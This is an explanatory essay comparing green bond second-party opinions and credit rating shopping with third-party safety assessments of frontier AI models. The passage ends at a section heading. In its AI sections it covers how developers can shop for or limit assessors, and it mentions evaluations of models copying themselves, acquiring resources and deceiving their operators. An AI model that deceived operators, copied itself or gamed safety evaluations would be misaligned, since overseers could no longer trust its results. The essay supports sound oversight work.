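# What green bond external review teaches about paid third-party AI safety assessments

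## How green bond reviews and AI safety assessments are bought

A green bond is a bond whose issuer promises to spend the money it raises on environmental projects, such as wind farms, water treatment or efficient buildings. Companies, banks, cities and national governments sell them. Before the sale, the issuer usually hires an outside firm to read its plans and give an opinion on whether the bond fits a set of voluntary market guidelines. Outside assessments of this kind are called external reviews. When the party being assessed chooses and pays the assessor, the arrangement is called an issuer-pays model. Companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to do something similar by letting outside organisations test their models or examine their safety claims, mostly on privately negotiated terms. Green bond issuers have used external reviews since 2008, while AI assessment is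 only a few years old.

### What the issuer promises

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The issuer pays interest and returns the principal on a fixed date. Repayment of a green bond generally does not depend on whether the projects it funds succeed, according to *Labeled Bonds Market Overview H1 2025* by the investment research company MSCI. Investors therefore can't tell from on-time payments whether the issuer built a promised wind farm.

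The guidelines in general use are the *Green Bond Principles* (2025), first published in 2014 by the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body. They define a green bond as one whose proceeds "or an equivalent amount" go exclusively to eligible green projects, new or existing. An issuer may therefore refinance an existing wind farm, and it need not trace the specific money it raised from investors. Both allowances are convenient for issuers, but they also mean that the evidence of compliance is mostly in the issuer's own accounts.

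A bond has to fit four components to count as green under the Principles. The first is use of proceeds, for which ICMA lists ten broad project categories, from renewable energy to green buildings, without taking a position on which technologies are best. For the second, project evaluation and selection, the issuer should tell investors how it decides which projects qualify and how it handles their social and environmental risks. The third, management of proceeds, means placing the money, or an equal sum, in a sub-account or tracking it through a formal internal process. The fourth, reporting, means publishing a list of projects, with the amounts and the expected impact, every year until the issuer has allocated all the money. ICMA also recommends that the issuer explain all this in a public document, usually called a green bond framework, and appoint an external reviewer.

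An issuer's green commitments do not bind it the way its duty to repay does. Paul Rose points out in *Sustainability Verification*, an American law review article, that a framework is not a contract. The bond's legal documents usually make clear that an issuer who spends the money on something else has not defaulted. ICMA also states in a disclaimer that the Principles create no rights or liability, and that the banks that underwrite a bond are not responsible if the issuer breaks its green commitments.

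Rose's example is a British government green bond of October 2021. The investor presentation listed eligible spending, including clean transport and hydrogen, and excluded fossil fuel exploration, weapons and nuclear power. It also warned that "no assurance is given" that any project would finish as expected or achieve its aims. Investors placed more than £74 billion of orders for £6 billion of bonds.

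Lawyers have proposed firmer terms. An issuer could promise in the contract to use the proceeds as described, give investors the right to sell back part of their holding if the money is spent on something else, or pay a higher interest rate after a breach. Rose says issuers decline because they want to stay free to switch projects, they fear lawsuits, and they can sell the bonds without these terms. Fraud law helps only a little, because it covers misleading statements and issuers' lawyers write enough caveats to avoid making one. Rose calls the result a "commitment gap", which reviewers fill. A stricter contract would still leave work for a reviewer, since somebody would have to establish that the issuer had broken it.

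### One review, from framework to publication

Rose follows the case of the North American Development Bank, an ordinary customer for a review. The United States and Mexico created the bank to finance environmental infrastructure along their border. It sold its first green bond, for 125 million Swiss francs, in 2018. Its 2020 framework covered four of ICMA's ten categories: renewable energy, water and wastewater, energy efficiency, and pollution control. The bank's board would certify each project. The bank would hold unspent money in cash or in its investment portfolio and allocate it within 24 months. The wording on disclosure was softer, stating that the bank "will endeavor" to keep information about allocations on its website.

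The bank then hired Sustainalytics, a leading reviewer at the time. Sustainalytics read public and non-public documents and had the bank's representatives confirm that they had supplied all the relevant information and that the bank was responsible for its accuracy. Its analysts reviewed each spending category in turn. Under energy efficiency, for instance, they noted that the bank allowed fossil fuel equipment only if it made up 20% or less of a comprehensive retrofit. They approved of this limit and encouraged the bank to report energy performance for each project. They concluded that the framework was "credible and impactful" and aligned with all four components of the Principles.

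The bank put the opinion on its website with its other material for investors. Because an issuer uses its framework as a template for all its green bonds, a single opinion can support several sales. Rose finds the reasoning in such opinions "fairly simple and unadorned", with little detail on why the reviewer reached its view, but thinks the opinions are important in reassuring investors.

Moody's, the credit rating agency, separately assessed how likely the same issuer was to repay its debt. It wrote little about the environment in its report, beyond noting that the bank's 2020 bonds "were marketed as 'green'". Anyone who wanted to know whether the bonds deserved that label had to rely on Sustainalytics or investigate for themselves.

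Reviews are cheap by the standards of finance. Rose cites an estimate by the economist Malcolm Baker and colleagues that a review costs $10,000 to $50,000, depending on the size of the issue. For a $500 million bond, $50,000 is 0.01% of the sum raised. The issuer also pays for the staff time needed to select projects, track the money and write the annual reports.

### Four kinds of external review

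Sustainalytics sold the bank a second-party opinion (SPO), the most common kind of external review. ICMA's *Guidelines for Green, Social, Sustainability and Sustainability-Linked Bonds External Reviews* (2022) distinguish SPOs from verification, certification and scoring. People in the market often call all four "verification", as Rose does in his title.

An SPO normally comes before the sale. The reviewer compares the issuer's framework, or a particular bond, with all the core components of the Principles. It should also assess the environmental features of the intended projects, the benefits the issuer is aiming for and any material risks. The reviewer is judging a plan, since there may be no finished project yet.

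Verification is a narrower test against designated criteria, which may be an outside standard or the issuer's own claims. After the sale, an accounting firm might check that the issuer's internal tracking works and that the money went to eligible projects. ICMA recommends this check for green bonds but does not require it. Providers also offer lighter reviews at this stage. The *Report Review Methodology* of ISS-Corporate, a large reviewer, describes a one-time assessment of the issuer's report on its spending and impact, in which analysts rely on that report and the issuer's own documents.

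Certification means that a qualified third party has tested the bond against a recognised external standard or label. The best-known scheme belongs to the Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit. An issuer hires an approved verifier before the sale and, if the bond passes, may use the scheme's mark in its marketing. After the sale, the issuer must obtain another assurance report to confirm the certificate. The issuer pays the verifier's charges plus a registration fee, which Rose gives as a tenth of a basis point of the principal, or $5,000 on a $500 million bond.

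Scoring or rating puts the bond on a scale. Under a method published in 2016, Moody's graded bonds from GB1 (excellent) to GB5 (poor) on five weighted factors. Use of proceeds counted for 40%, reporting for 20%, the issuer's organisation and its management of proceeds for 15% each, and disclosure for 10%. Each factor was marked from 1 (best) to 5. A bond with a 3 for use of proceeds and a 1 for everything else would average 1.8 and get a GB2, "very good". Moody's also capped the overall grade of any bond that did badly on use of proceeds, so that high marks on other factors could not make up for a poor choice of projects.

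Providers can combine these services. S&P Global Ratings, for example, issues SPOs that may carry a shade of light, medium or dark green, so investors learn something about how green a bond is as well as how it fits the Principles. The 2026 edition of ICMA's guidelines, which ICMA summarises in *External Reviews*, distinguishes more clearly between reviews before a sale, reviews after it and assessments of the issuer as a whole.

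### How the model began and spread

Investors were the first customers for an outside opinion. In 2007 a group of Swedish pension funds, alarmed by that year's report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, wanted to invest in climate projects without taking on unfamiliar credit risk. They approached the Swedish bank SEB, which contacted the World Bank because it had environmental projects to finance and a strong credit rating. The funds couldn't judge whether a project would help the environment, so the parties brought in CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, to provide "a credible view" on that question (World Bank, 2019). The World Bank says the conversations were often difficult because people in finance, development and science used different terminology.

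In November 2008, the World Bank issued the bond, borrowing 2.325 billion Swedish kronor for six years at 3.5%, a quarter of a percentage point above Swedish government bonds, with SEB as sole lead manager (World Bank, 2008). The arrangement included criteria for eligible projects, a second opinion from CICERO and reporting on impact, and later issuers copied it. The pension funds that wanted the opinion had taken part in the talks with the reviewer, but in the standard model that followed, the issuer hires the reviewer and investors read the finished opinion.

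Ten years later, CICERO (2018) counted more than 100 second opinions, covering bonds worth over $125 billion. Its clients included the first city to sell a green bond (Gothenburg), the first company (the Swedish property company Vasakronan) and the first Asian government (Indonesia). The market has since grown too large for any single research centre to review. The Climate Bonds Initiative's *Sustainable Debt Global State of the Market 2025* counts $653.5 billion of green debt that met the organisation's screening criteria in 2025, from 870 issuers in 2,612 deals, and a cumulative total of about $4.2 trillion.

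Over 97% of green bond issuance uses the Green Bond Principles as its reference, according to ICMA's *Taskforce on Official Standards and the Green Bond Principles* (2026). The Principles only recommend an outside review, which may be partial and has no deadline, so this figure is not the share of issuance that had a full review. The European Union's separate green bond label does require a review. In one database, about 80% of sustainability bonds had a second-party opinion in 2023. MSCI warned in 2025 that many self-labelled bonds had no third-party assessment against recognised frameworks.

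More than 40 reviewers have told ICMA that they follow its guidelines, though ICMA says it has not investigated whether any of them comply. The reviewers include the big credit rating agencies or their affiliates (S&P, Moody's and Sustainable Fitch), inspection companies such as DNV and Bureau Veritas, accounting firms, and local specialists from Bolivia to Kuwait. S&P, which bought CICERO's review business in 2022, listed 884 documents in its public library in mid-2025. Sustainalytics announced in *Use of Proceeds SPOs* that it was leaving the SPO business after more than a decade, with the wind-down taking effect in the first quarter of 2026.

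### Who assesses frontier AI

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like bond issuers, they state in advance what they intend to do. In a safety framework, a developer names the severe risks it will watch for, such as a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. It also explains how it will measure those risks and which protections it will add if a model crosses a given threshold. Anthropic published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year. When a developer releases a new model, it usually also publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and test results. The system card often includes the developer's own summary of outside assessors' findings.

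Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, for example, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR. In preliminary tests, the team found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without human help. OpenAI reported this in the system card and disclosed that the team had been unable to train the model further for the task and had not tested the final version.

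METR, based in California, still concentrates on what models can do on their own. Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive their operators. Among other private assessors, Irregular assesses cyberattack risks and SecureBio assesses biological risks. Governments also have assessors. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to models before and after release.

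Most third-party AI safety assessment has been voluntary. A developer decides whether to admit an assessor, and the two then negotiate which version of the model the assessor may test and for how long, how much of its inner workings the assessor may see, and what the assessor may publish. ICMA's Principles give green bond reviewers a common starting point on such matters, but AI assessors have had no equally settled guide. Reports on a set of tests are much more common than attestations, which are signed statements that a specified claim meets specified criteria.

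Only some AI safety assessments are bought in the usual sense. Some private assessors charge fees. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free model access and computing credits. Taxpayers fund the government institutes. All of these assessors need access from the developer, which can refuse it whether or not it is paying for the assessment.

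Green bond opinions and AI safety assessments also differ in who relies on them. A green bond opinion is written mainly for investors, who can decline to buy the bond if the opinion doesn't convince them. An AI safety claim reaches business customers, governments, shareholders, the developer's own staff and the general public. Members of the public who find a system card unconvincing have no purchase to decline and still bear the risk.

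| Role | Green bonds | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the claim | Issuer | Frontier developer |
| Where the claim appears | Green bond framework and annual reports | Safety framework and system card |
| Usual yardstick | ICMA's Green Bond Principles | Mostly the developer's own framework |
| Examines the claim | External reviewer | Private or government third-party assessor |
| Chooses the examiner | Issuer | Usually the developer, by granting access |
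| Pays | Issuer | Developer, donors or taxpayers |
| Relies on the result | Investors | Customers, governments, shareholders, staff and the public |

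## When a paid opinion carries information, and how opinion shopping removes it

Because the issuer chooses and pays the reviewer, a favourable opinion gives an investor information about the bond only if an issuer with a weak plan would have found it harder to get the same opinion. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants, product certificates and credit ratings. Their results apply to green bonds and AI assessments with a few changes.

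### What makes a signal credible

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) sets out the basic condition for a signal to carry information. An employer can't observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, so it looks at things it can observe, such as education. Education takes money, time and effort, and employers can use it to tell good applicants from poor ones only if getting it is less of a burden for the good ones.

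In his numerical example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who met the requirement would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 they could get with no education. A more productive applicant who meets it keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the more productive applicants get the education, and the employer is right to treat it as a sign of productivity. The same holds for any requirement between 1 and 2. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

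A signal is credible if it is harder to send when the claim is false. Paying for a green bond review doesn't meet this condition, because sound and unsound issuers can both afford the same modest fee. A sound issuer may spend less on preparation, because it already has a list of projects and a way of tracking the money. But the reviewer has to create most of the difference between them by being willing to reject some issuers or require expensive changes to their plans.

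Spence also noted that education may be a signal for some kinds of job and not for others. Similarly, a review may be a signal for some claims about an issuer and not for others. An issuer with no tracking system may find it hard to get an opinion that it has one, but quite easy to get an opinion that its projects will help the climate.

### Why a paid reviewer might refuse

A reviewer that turns an issuer away loses a fee. The usual explanation for why it might do so anyway is that it has a reputation to protect. Spence's job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, and many bond issuers are in a similar position. Reviewers, however, work in the market repeatedly. Sustainalytics, for example, advertised a portfolio of more than 600 second-party opinions. Rose calls such firms "reputational intermediaries". An issuer that investors don't know relies on the reputation of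 a reviewer they do know, and the reviewer could lose all its future business if investors stopped believing it.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models how strong this restraint is for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. In a two-period version of the model, an agency gives a bad investment a good rating if today's profit from doing so exceeds the future profit it expects to lose. That expected loss is the future profit multiplied by the chance that the investment defaults and exposes the agency. If one bad investment in four defaults, future profit must be worth more than four times today's profit to keep the agency honest; if one in fifty defaults, it must be worth more than fifty times. The restraint therefore weakens towards the end of a boom, when the agency expects less future business.

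Green bond reviewers are less likely than rating agencies to be caught giving a bad opinion. A borrower who can't pay eventually misses a payment, and the default becomes public. Neglecting green projects doesn't cause a missed payment, so a bad review comes to light only if someone checks the projects.

People in the early green bond market put more faith in reputation than this. Around 2016, the journalist Owen Sanderson wrote in *How can the worth of green investments be proved?* that an issuer already considering a green bond was unlikely to try to game the label, because a green bond saved the issuer no interest and brought only credibility, which a substandard bond would destroy. Christopher Flensborg of SEB, the bank that arranged the first World Bank green bond, told Sanderson that the credibility would turn negative for an issuer "found to be non-compliant". That may well be true,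 but someone has to discover the non-compliance first. Sanderson's argument also depends on the label bringing no financial gain, and an issuer who can borrow more cheaply with it has a motive to game it.

### How little a certifier may choose to reveal

An honest reviewer can still reveal very little. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied certifiers that learn what sellers know about their own goods and then choose what to publish. In a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

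A simplified example shows why sellers would pay for a certificate from which buyers learn almost nothing. Suppose the goods on sale are worth between 0 and 100, with equal numbers at each value, and the certifier passes all but the worthless ones. Buyers assume that a good without a certificate is worth nothing, and they pay 50, the average value, for a good with one. Every seller will therefore pay up to 50 to be certified.

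DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, concluded that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate markets where sellers design the tests and choose what information to provide. They also found that a social planner could make the market more informative, and reduce wasteful spending on tests, by raising the standard for a pass.

Most second-party opinions conclude in their headline that a framework aligns with the Green Bond Principles, which is a pass of this kind. A graded opinion, such as one with S&P's shades of green, can reveal more. Lizzeri's result also implies that the popularity of reviews is weak evidence that they are informative. If investors regard a bond without an opinion as suspect, nearly every issuer will buy one, even if the opinions contain little information.

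### One pass, or the best of three

Suppose that 70 of every 100 issuers are sound, meaning they will do what their frameworks promise, and 30 are unsound. A reviewer passes all the sound issuers and mistakenly passes 20% of the unsound ones, which is 6 issuers. Of the 76 issuers with a pass, 70 are sound, so a pass can raise an investor's confidence in an issuer from 70% to about 92%. An issuer can make a pass less informative without corrupting anybody, by shopping for a favorable opinion.

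An issuer is opinion shopping when it approaches reviewers one after another and publishes only a pass. If each unsound issuer tries up to three reviewers, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. The other 48.8% of unsound issuers, between 14 and 15 of the 30, get a pass. About 85 issuers now have a pass and 70 of them are sound, so the investor's confidence should fall to 83%. This happens even if no reviewer lowers its standards or knows that the others saw the same plan. With ten attempts, confidence falls to 72%, and if every issuer passes, it returns to the investor's initial 70%.

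| What happens | Unsound issuers with a pass, out of 30 | Confidence that an issuer with a pass is sound |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 6 | 92% |
| Up to three reviews, issuer publishes only a pass | 14.6 | 83% |
| Three reviews, issuer publishes all of them and all are passes | 0.2 | 99.7% |
| Every issuer passes | 30 | 70% |

Opinion shopping removes information because the issuer can hide refusals, not because it commissions extra reviews. If issuers had to publish all three reviews, an unsound issuer would get three passes only 0.8% of the time, and an investor who saw three passes could be almost certain that the issuer was sound. When issuers may hide refusals, the same three reviews leave investors with less information than a single review would.

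The drop in confidence also depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers err independently, because opinion shopping helps an issuer only when reviewers disagree. If they all used the same checklist and made identical mistakes, an issuer who failed once would fail every time, and confidence would still be 92% after three attempts.

Issuers can also have honest reasons to seek a second opinion, because real reviewers sometimes refuse sound issuers. If each reviewer passed only 80% of them, 14 of the 70 sound issuers would lack a pass after one review, and fewer than one would after three attempts. A ban on second opinions would hurt the wrongly refused issuers. If they instead had to disclose the earlier refusal, they could still get another review and explain why the first reviewer was wrong, although some investors might hold the refusal against them anyway.

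### Two things that look like shopping

An investor who finds an unsound issuer with a favourable opinion can't conclude that the issuer shopped for it, because lenient reviewing can produce the same result. If no issuer ever approached a second reviewer but each reviewer passed 48.8% of unsound issuers, confidence in a pass would again be 83%, and the published opinions would look just like those in the market with three attempts. The two problems need different remedies. Forcing issuers to reveal refusals would help with shopping, but would do little where reviewers hardly ever refuse. Lenient reviewers need a higher standard or a stronger reason to apply the one they have.

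Issuers may also compare reviewers to find a strict one. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) models certifiers that compete on both fees and standards. They end up with different standards, so a seller's choice of certifier conveys information about its quality. In the example above, a strict reviewer who passed only 5% of unsound issuers would raise confidence to 98%, and a sound issuer might pay extra for that. The extra fee benefits the issuer only if investors know which reviewers are strict.

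This useful behaviour can become opinion shopping when refusals are hidden. Bolton and colleagues describe work by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole in which sellers may try the most demanding certifier first and go to an easier one if they fail. The strategy works because buyers don't see the failure. An investor who sees only the easier reviewer's opinion can't tell whether a stricter reviewer refused the issuer or the issuer went to the easier one first because it charged less.

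### Models of shopping

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) explains how ratings can become inflated even when every agency reports honestly. An issuer collects several ratings and publishes the most favourable, and some investors don't allow for this selection. As Bolton and colleagues summarise the finding, noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to shop.

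If each rating equals the true quality plus a random error that follows a bell curve, the highest of three ratings is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. If the standard deviation is 10 points on a 100-point scale, the published rating overstates quality by about 8.5 points. If it is 1 point, the rating overstates quality by less than a point. Shopping therefore inflates ratings most for complex assets, on which honest experts disagree. Experts have less room to disagree about a plan to build a wind farm than about a plan to make a steelworks somewhat cleaner.

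Bolton and colleagues added agencies that may lie. In their model, an investment is good or bad with equal probability, and each agency receives an imperfect private signal of its quality. The agency posts a fee and shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating. Some investors are sophisticated and allow for the agency's incentives, while others are "trusting" and take a published rating at face value. Trusting investors needn't be foolish. Bolton and colleagues mention pension fund managers whose pay depends only slightly on how their investments perform, and rules that allow managers to buy only highly rated assets.

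Their most surprising result is that two honest agencies leave investors as a whole worse off than one honest agency does, even though two ratings could provide more information. The second agency gives the issuer another chance to get a good rating and sell at a high price to trusting investors. Sophisticated investors then stay out of deals they ought to take part in. Two honest agencies are still better for investors than a monopoly that inflates its ratings. If issuers had to buy ratings from both agencies, shopping would disappear and investors would get all the information available.

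Lizzeri had found that competition among certifiers can lead to full revelation of information, which seems to contradict this. Bolton and colleagues point out that certifiers in models like Lizzeri's commit to a disclosure rule, whereas rating agencies make no such commitment and issuers can decline to publish a rating. Investors who take ratings at face value make the problem worse. A new entrant to the market for green bond reviews could therefore improve or damage it, depending on whether the opinions that issuers dislike are published.

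Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, found that issuers still disclose ratings selectively when all investors are assumed to be fully rational. If investors know that an agency has produced a rating, the issuer has to publish it, because they would read silence as bad news. If they don't know which agencies the issuer contacted, a silent issuer may simply not have another rating to publish. Investors can correct the price for the average bias, like the investor above who lowers 92% to 83%. But they still can't tell a sound issuer who obtained one review from an unsound one who obtained three, so they invest less wisely.

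Bolton and colleagues used their model to examine a reform that Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, negotiated with the three main rating agencies in 2008. Issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating, but the issuer can still withhold a rating it dislikes. Requiring automatic disclosure of every rating an issuer has paid for also ends the shopping. However, an agency paid upfront has less reason to work hard, so somebody must also check its methods. Issuers and agencies could also talk informally before a formal rating exists, and a disclosure rule would not easily cover those conversations.

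*On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that requiring flat fees can also make certificates vaguer. A certifier that may charge only a flat fee needs weak and strong sellers to be willing to pay the same price, and it can manage this by grouping some of them under the same certificate. In the paper's model, where buyers are fully rational, this reduces neither the certifier's profit nor the efficiency of trade, but buyers know less about what they are buying. The result holds only if the certifier is free to redesign its certificates.

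### What happened with credit ratings

Credit ratings have a longer record than green bond opinions, and defaults eventually show which ratings were wrong. Readers paid for the first securities ratings, which John Moody sold in a printed volume in 1909. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that these ratings moved bond yields and reduced the gap in knowledge between market participants. No regulation required anyone to use them, so the effect must have come from the information.

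The large American agencies later switched to charging issuers, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds would have raised Moody's ratings as well, so it can't explain why the difference disappeared.

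The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points), or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues report in the published version of the study that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where it had more temptation to please the issuer. Both ratings of each bond were available for comparison, so the rise suggests leniency more than issuers hiding bad ratings.

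Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, offers a different explanation of the same episode, in which S&P's ratings rose because S&P knew more about the issuers. A rating agency that has a contract with an issuer has a closer relationship with it, and the issuer may tell the agency things that the public doesn't know. Bonsall compared agencies that had switched to charging issuers with agencies that still charged investors, and found that the issuer-paid ratings became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default.

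Both effects could have been present. Private information is probably most useful for weaker borrowers, and agencies also have most to gain from rating those borrowers generously, so the rise in ratings among low-quality bonds fits either explanation. The link with higher fees is harder to explain on Bonsall's account. But agencies also became better at predicting default, which we wouldn't expect if they had merely sold better grades. Issuer payment probably raised ratings modestly in the 1970s without making them uninformative.

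Ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) before the 2008 financial crisis have a much worse record. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices called tranches. The safest tranche was paid first and usually had the top rating, AAA. The larger the AAA tranche, the more money the bank could raise cheaply, so the rating agency's decision on its size was worth a great deal to the bank.

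*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses internal data from the rating process of one of the three major rating agencies, covering 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. It compares the AAA share produced by the agency's model with the share the agency approved. In 84% of cases the agency had raised the share, in the issuer's favour, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points.

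The agency's adjustments to the model's results helped the weakest deals most. Among the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, the model allowed 42.6% of the deal to be rated AAA, but the agency approved 69.4%. Among the fifth with the largest AAA tranches under the model, the adjustment was close to zero.

Griffin and Tang found that the manager's experience, insurance and other protections could not justify the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments had more downgrades by July 2009. If the agency had followed its model and its own default standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, several grades lower. Griffin and Tang estimated the difference in value at about $86 billion across the sample.

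They documented an agency departing from its own model, which is evidence of leniency but not of shopping. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, admitting in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". He added that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

Researchers can look for traces of those missing ratings. If issuers suppress bad ratings, tranches with one published rating should turn out worse than tranches with two, because the missing rating may have been a bad one. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz found this pattern in CDOs backed by other securities, though they call the evidence suggestive. Tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008.

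Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite pattern in defaults. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. Pure shopping can't explain that, and the paper attributes it to what it calls catering. The two agencies often disagreed about a deal's risks, yet they typically approved AAA tranches of identical size, and each adjusted upward beyond its model when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. An issuer who could credibly go elsewhere didn't have to, because the agency had already matched the competitor's answer. The possibility of shopping can therefore push a market towards the bottom row of the table, where everyone passes, even when hardly any shopping takes place.

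### What is known about green bonds

Green bond issuers have had ample opportunity to shop for opinions. Reviews are cheap, dozens of firms offer them, and an issuer can learn a reviewer's likely view in private. Before Sustainalytics left the business in 2026, it sold a "Use of Proceeds Assessment", in which its analysts judged an issuer's proposed spending categories within two to three weeks. The assessment was for the issuer's internal use only and cost less than a full second-party opinion. The issuer could put the price towards a full opinion within 12 months but did not have to buy one. An issuer who disliked the result could drop the plan, improve it, or take it to another reviewer, and investors would not know which it had done.

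Such a service can also give investors a better bond, because an issuer who learns early that a category is too loose can tighten it before the sale. That is different from taking the same plan to a new reviewer. The distinction is less clear when an issuer changes the plan just enough to pass, as banks did with CDOs when they redesigned a tranche to reach the minimum for a AAA rating.

Critics say that issuers do shop for opinions. Daniel Cash, an academic who studies credit ratings, told Eco-Business, in *'Second-party opinions'*, that issuers can move between reviewers to get the best result, and that this "keeps the ratings inflated". His claim is plausible, but he was describing what the issuer-pays model makes possible, and the article gives no documented case of an issuer receiving an unfavourable draft from one reviewer and publishing a favourable opinion from another.

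A former ratings analyst told Eco-Business that it was hard to find an opinion that criticised an issuer's performance target outright. Opinion shopping, lenient reviewers, or reviewers who quietly discourage bad deals would each produce that result. Vikram Puppala of Sustainalytics told Sanderson that the firm advised issuers not to use the green label if a bond wasn't green. If issuers took that advice, the firm did useful work that left no public record.

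The theory gives some reason to think that leniency is a larger problem than opinion shopping. Shopping is worthwhile when reviewers disagree, but reviewers who all check a framework against the same broad principles may seldom disagree about whether it passes. If the first reviewer will approve the framework, the issuer has no need to try others. To test this, researchers would need internal data like Griffin and Tang's, especially private assessments and abandoned drafts, which issuers and reviewers have little reason to share.

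### Developers' choice among AI assessors

Frontier AI developers have a similar power to choose, because they decide which assessors get access beyond what the public has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reports that developers usually grant this access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Outsiders often can't tell from public information whether a negative finding was softened or withheld. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other assessors, who know these contracts first-hand but also have an interest in how developers treat assessors.

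Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement that would prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. These terms would have to cover assessments that a developer stops early, as well as finished ones it dislikes. Otherwise a developer could end an engagement when the early results looked bad, and readers of the system card would learn only about the assessor who finished.

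For now, the small number of assessors limits ordinary opinion shopping. The private assessors specialise in different risks, so a developer who wants a second view on deception or cyberattacks has few places to go. But assessors may still be lenient, because they also have few developers to work with. An assessor that loses access to a leading developer loses much of its subject matter, even if it charges no fee. Bolton and colleagues found that rating agencies are more prone to inflate ratings for their most important customers.

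A developer can also get several attempts out of a single assessor by submitting different versions of a model, or by running several tests and highlighting the reassuring ones in its own summary. The calculation is the same as for three reviewers: if each test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, and the misses are independent, at least one of three tests will miss it 48.8% of the time. Retesting a model after the developer has fixed a fault is legitimate, but readers need to know about the fix and what the earlier test found.

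Restricting access has a similar effect to a lenient standard. Assessors with two days and no view of the model's inner workings will miss more than assessors with two months. If the lack of time raised their rate of mistaken passes from 20% to 60%, confidence in a pass in the earlier example would fall from 92% to 80%, even if the developer had approached only one assessor and published everything that assessor wrote.

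AI has one safeguard that green bonds mostly lack. Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it without asking permission, and Brundage and colleagues say that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. A developer who publishes a flattering assessment therefore risks having someone else contradict it within days. But this check doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, or claims about its security and its staff's decisions.

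Brundage and colleagues also want the number of auditors to grow quickly. More auditors would reduce the dependence on a handful of organisations and allow several to examine the same claim. They would also give each developer more chances to get a favourable opinion, which is a problem if developers may publish only the results they like. If developers have to disclose every assessor they engage and every assessment they abandon, the added auditors bring the market closer to the 99.7% in the table.

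## What it means for a reviewer to be independent

Organisations that review green bonds or test AI models usually call themselves independent, but often mean only that they are separate companies from their clients. How much the reviewer would lose by reporting an unfavourable finding matters more to anyone relying on the result.

### Four ways a refusal can cost the reviewer

A reviewer that gives an unfavorable opinion most obviously risks losing the fee from this client. It may also lose other business, because the client may buy ratings, data or consulting from the reviewer or its parent company. Its staff may put personal ties at risk, since they may have friends, former colleagues or a possible next employer at the client. Some reviewers also risk losing access to the client, without which they can't do their work at all.

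A reviewer can be free of one of these pressures and subject to another. An accountant with a thousand clients doesn't need the fee from any one of them, but she shouldn't audit one that her brother runs. An unpaid researcher may still depend completely on a company's permission to see its systems.

A reviewer's group can have much more than the fee at stake if it also sells the issuer other services. Suppose a reviewer charges an issuer $50,000 for an opinion, and its parent company sells the same issuer $1 million of credit ratings and data. If a refusal would drive the issuer away altogether, the group stands to lose $1.05 million, or 21 times the fee. Assume a one-in-four chance of exposure and, for simplicity, that all revenue is profit. Under Bolton and colleagues' test for an honest agency, future profit of $200,000 would be enough to keep the reviewer honest if only the fee were at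 stake, but it would take $4.2 million if the whole relationship were.

A large group may well have that much to lose, since a green bond scandal could also hurt its other products, so belonging to a group raises the penalty as well as the temptation.

### How ratings and data groups bought the specialists

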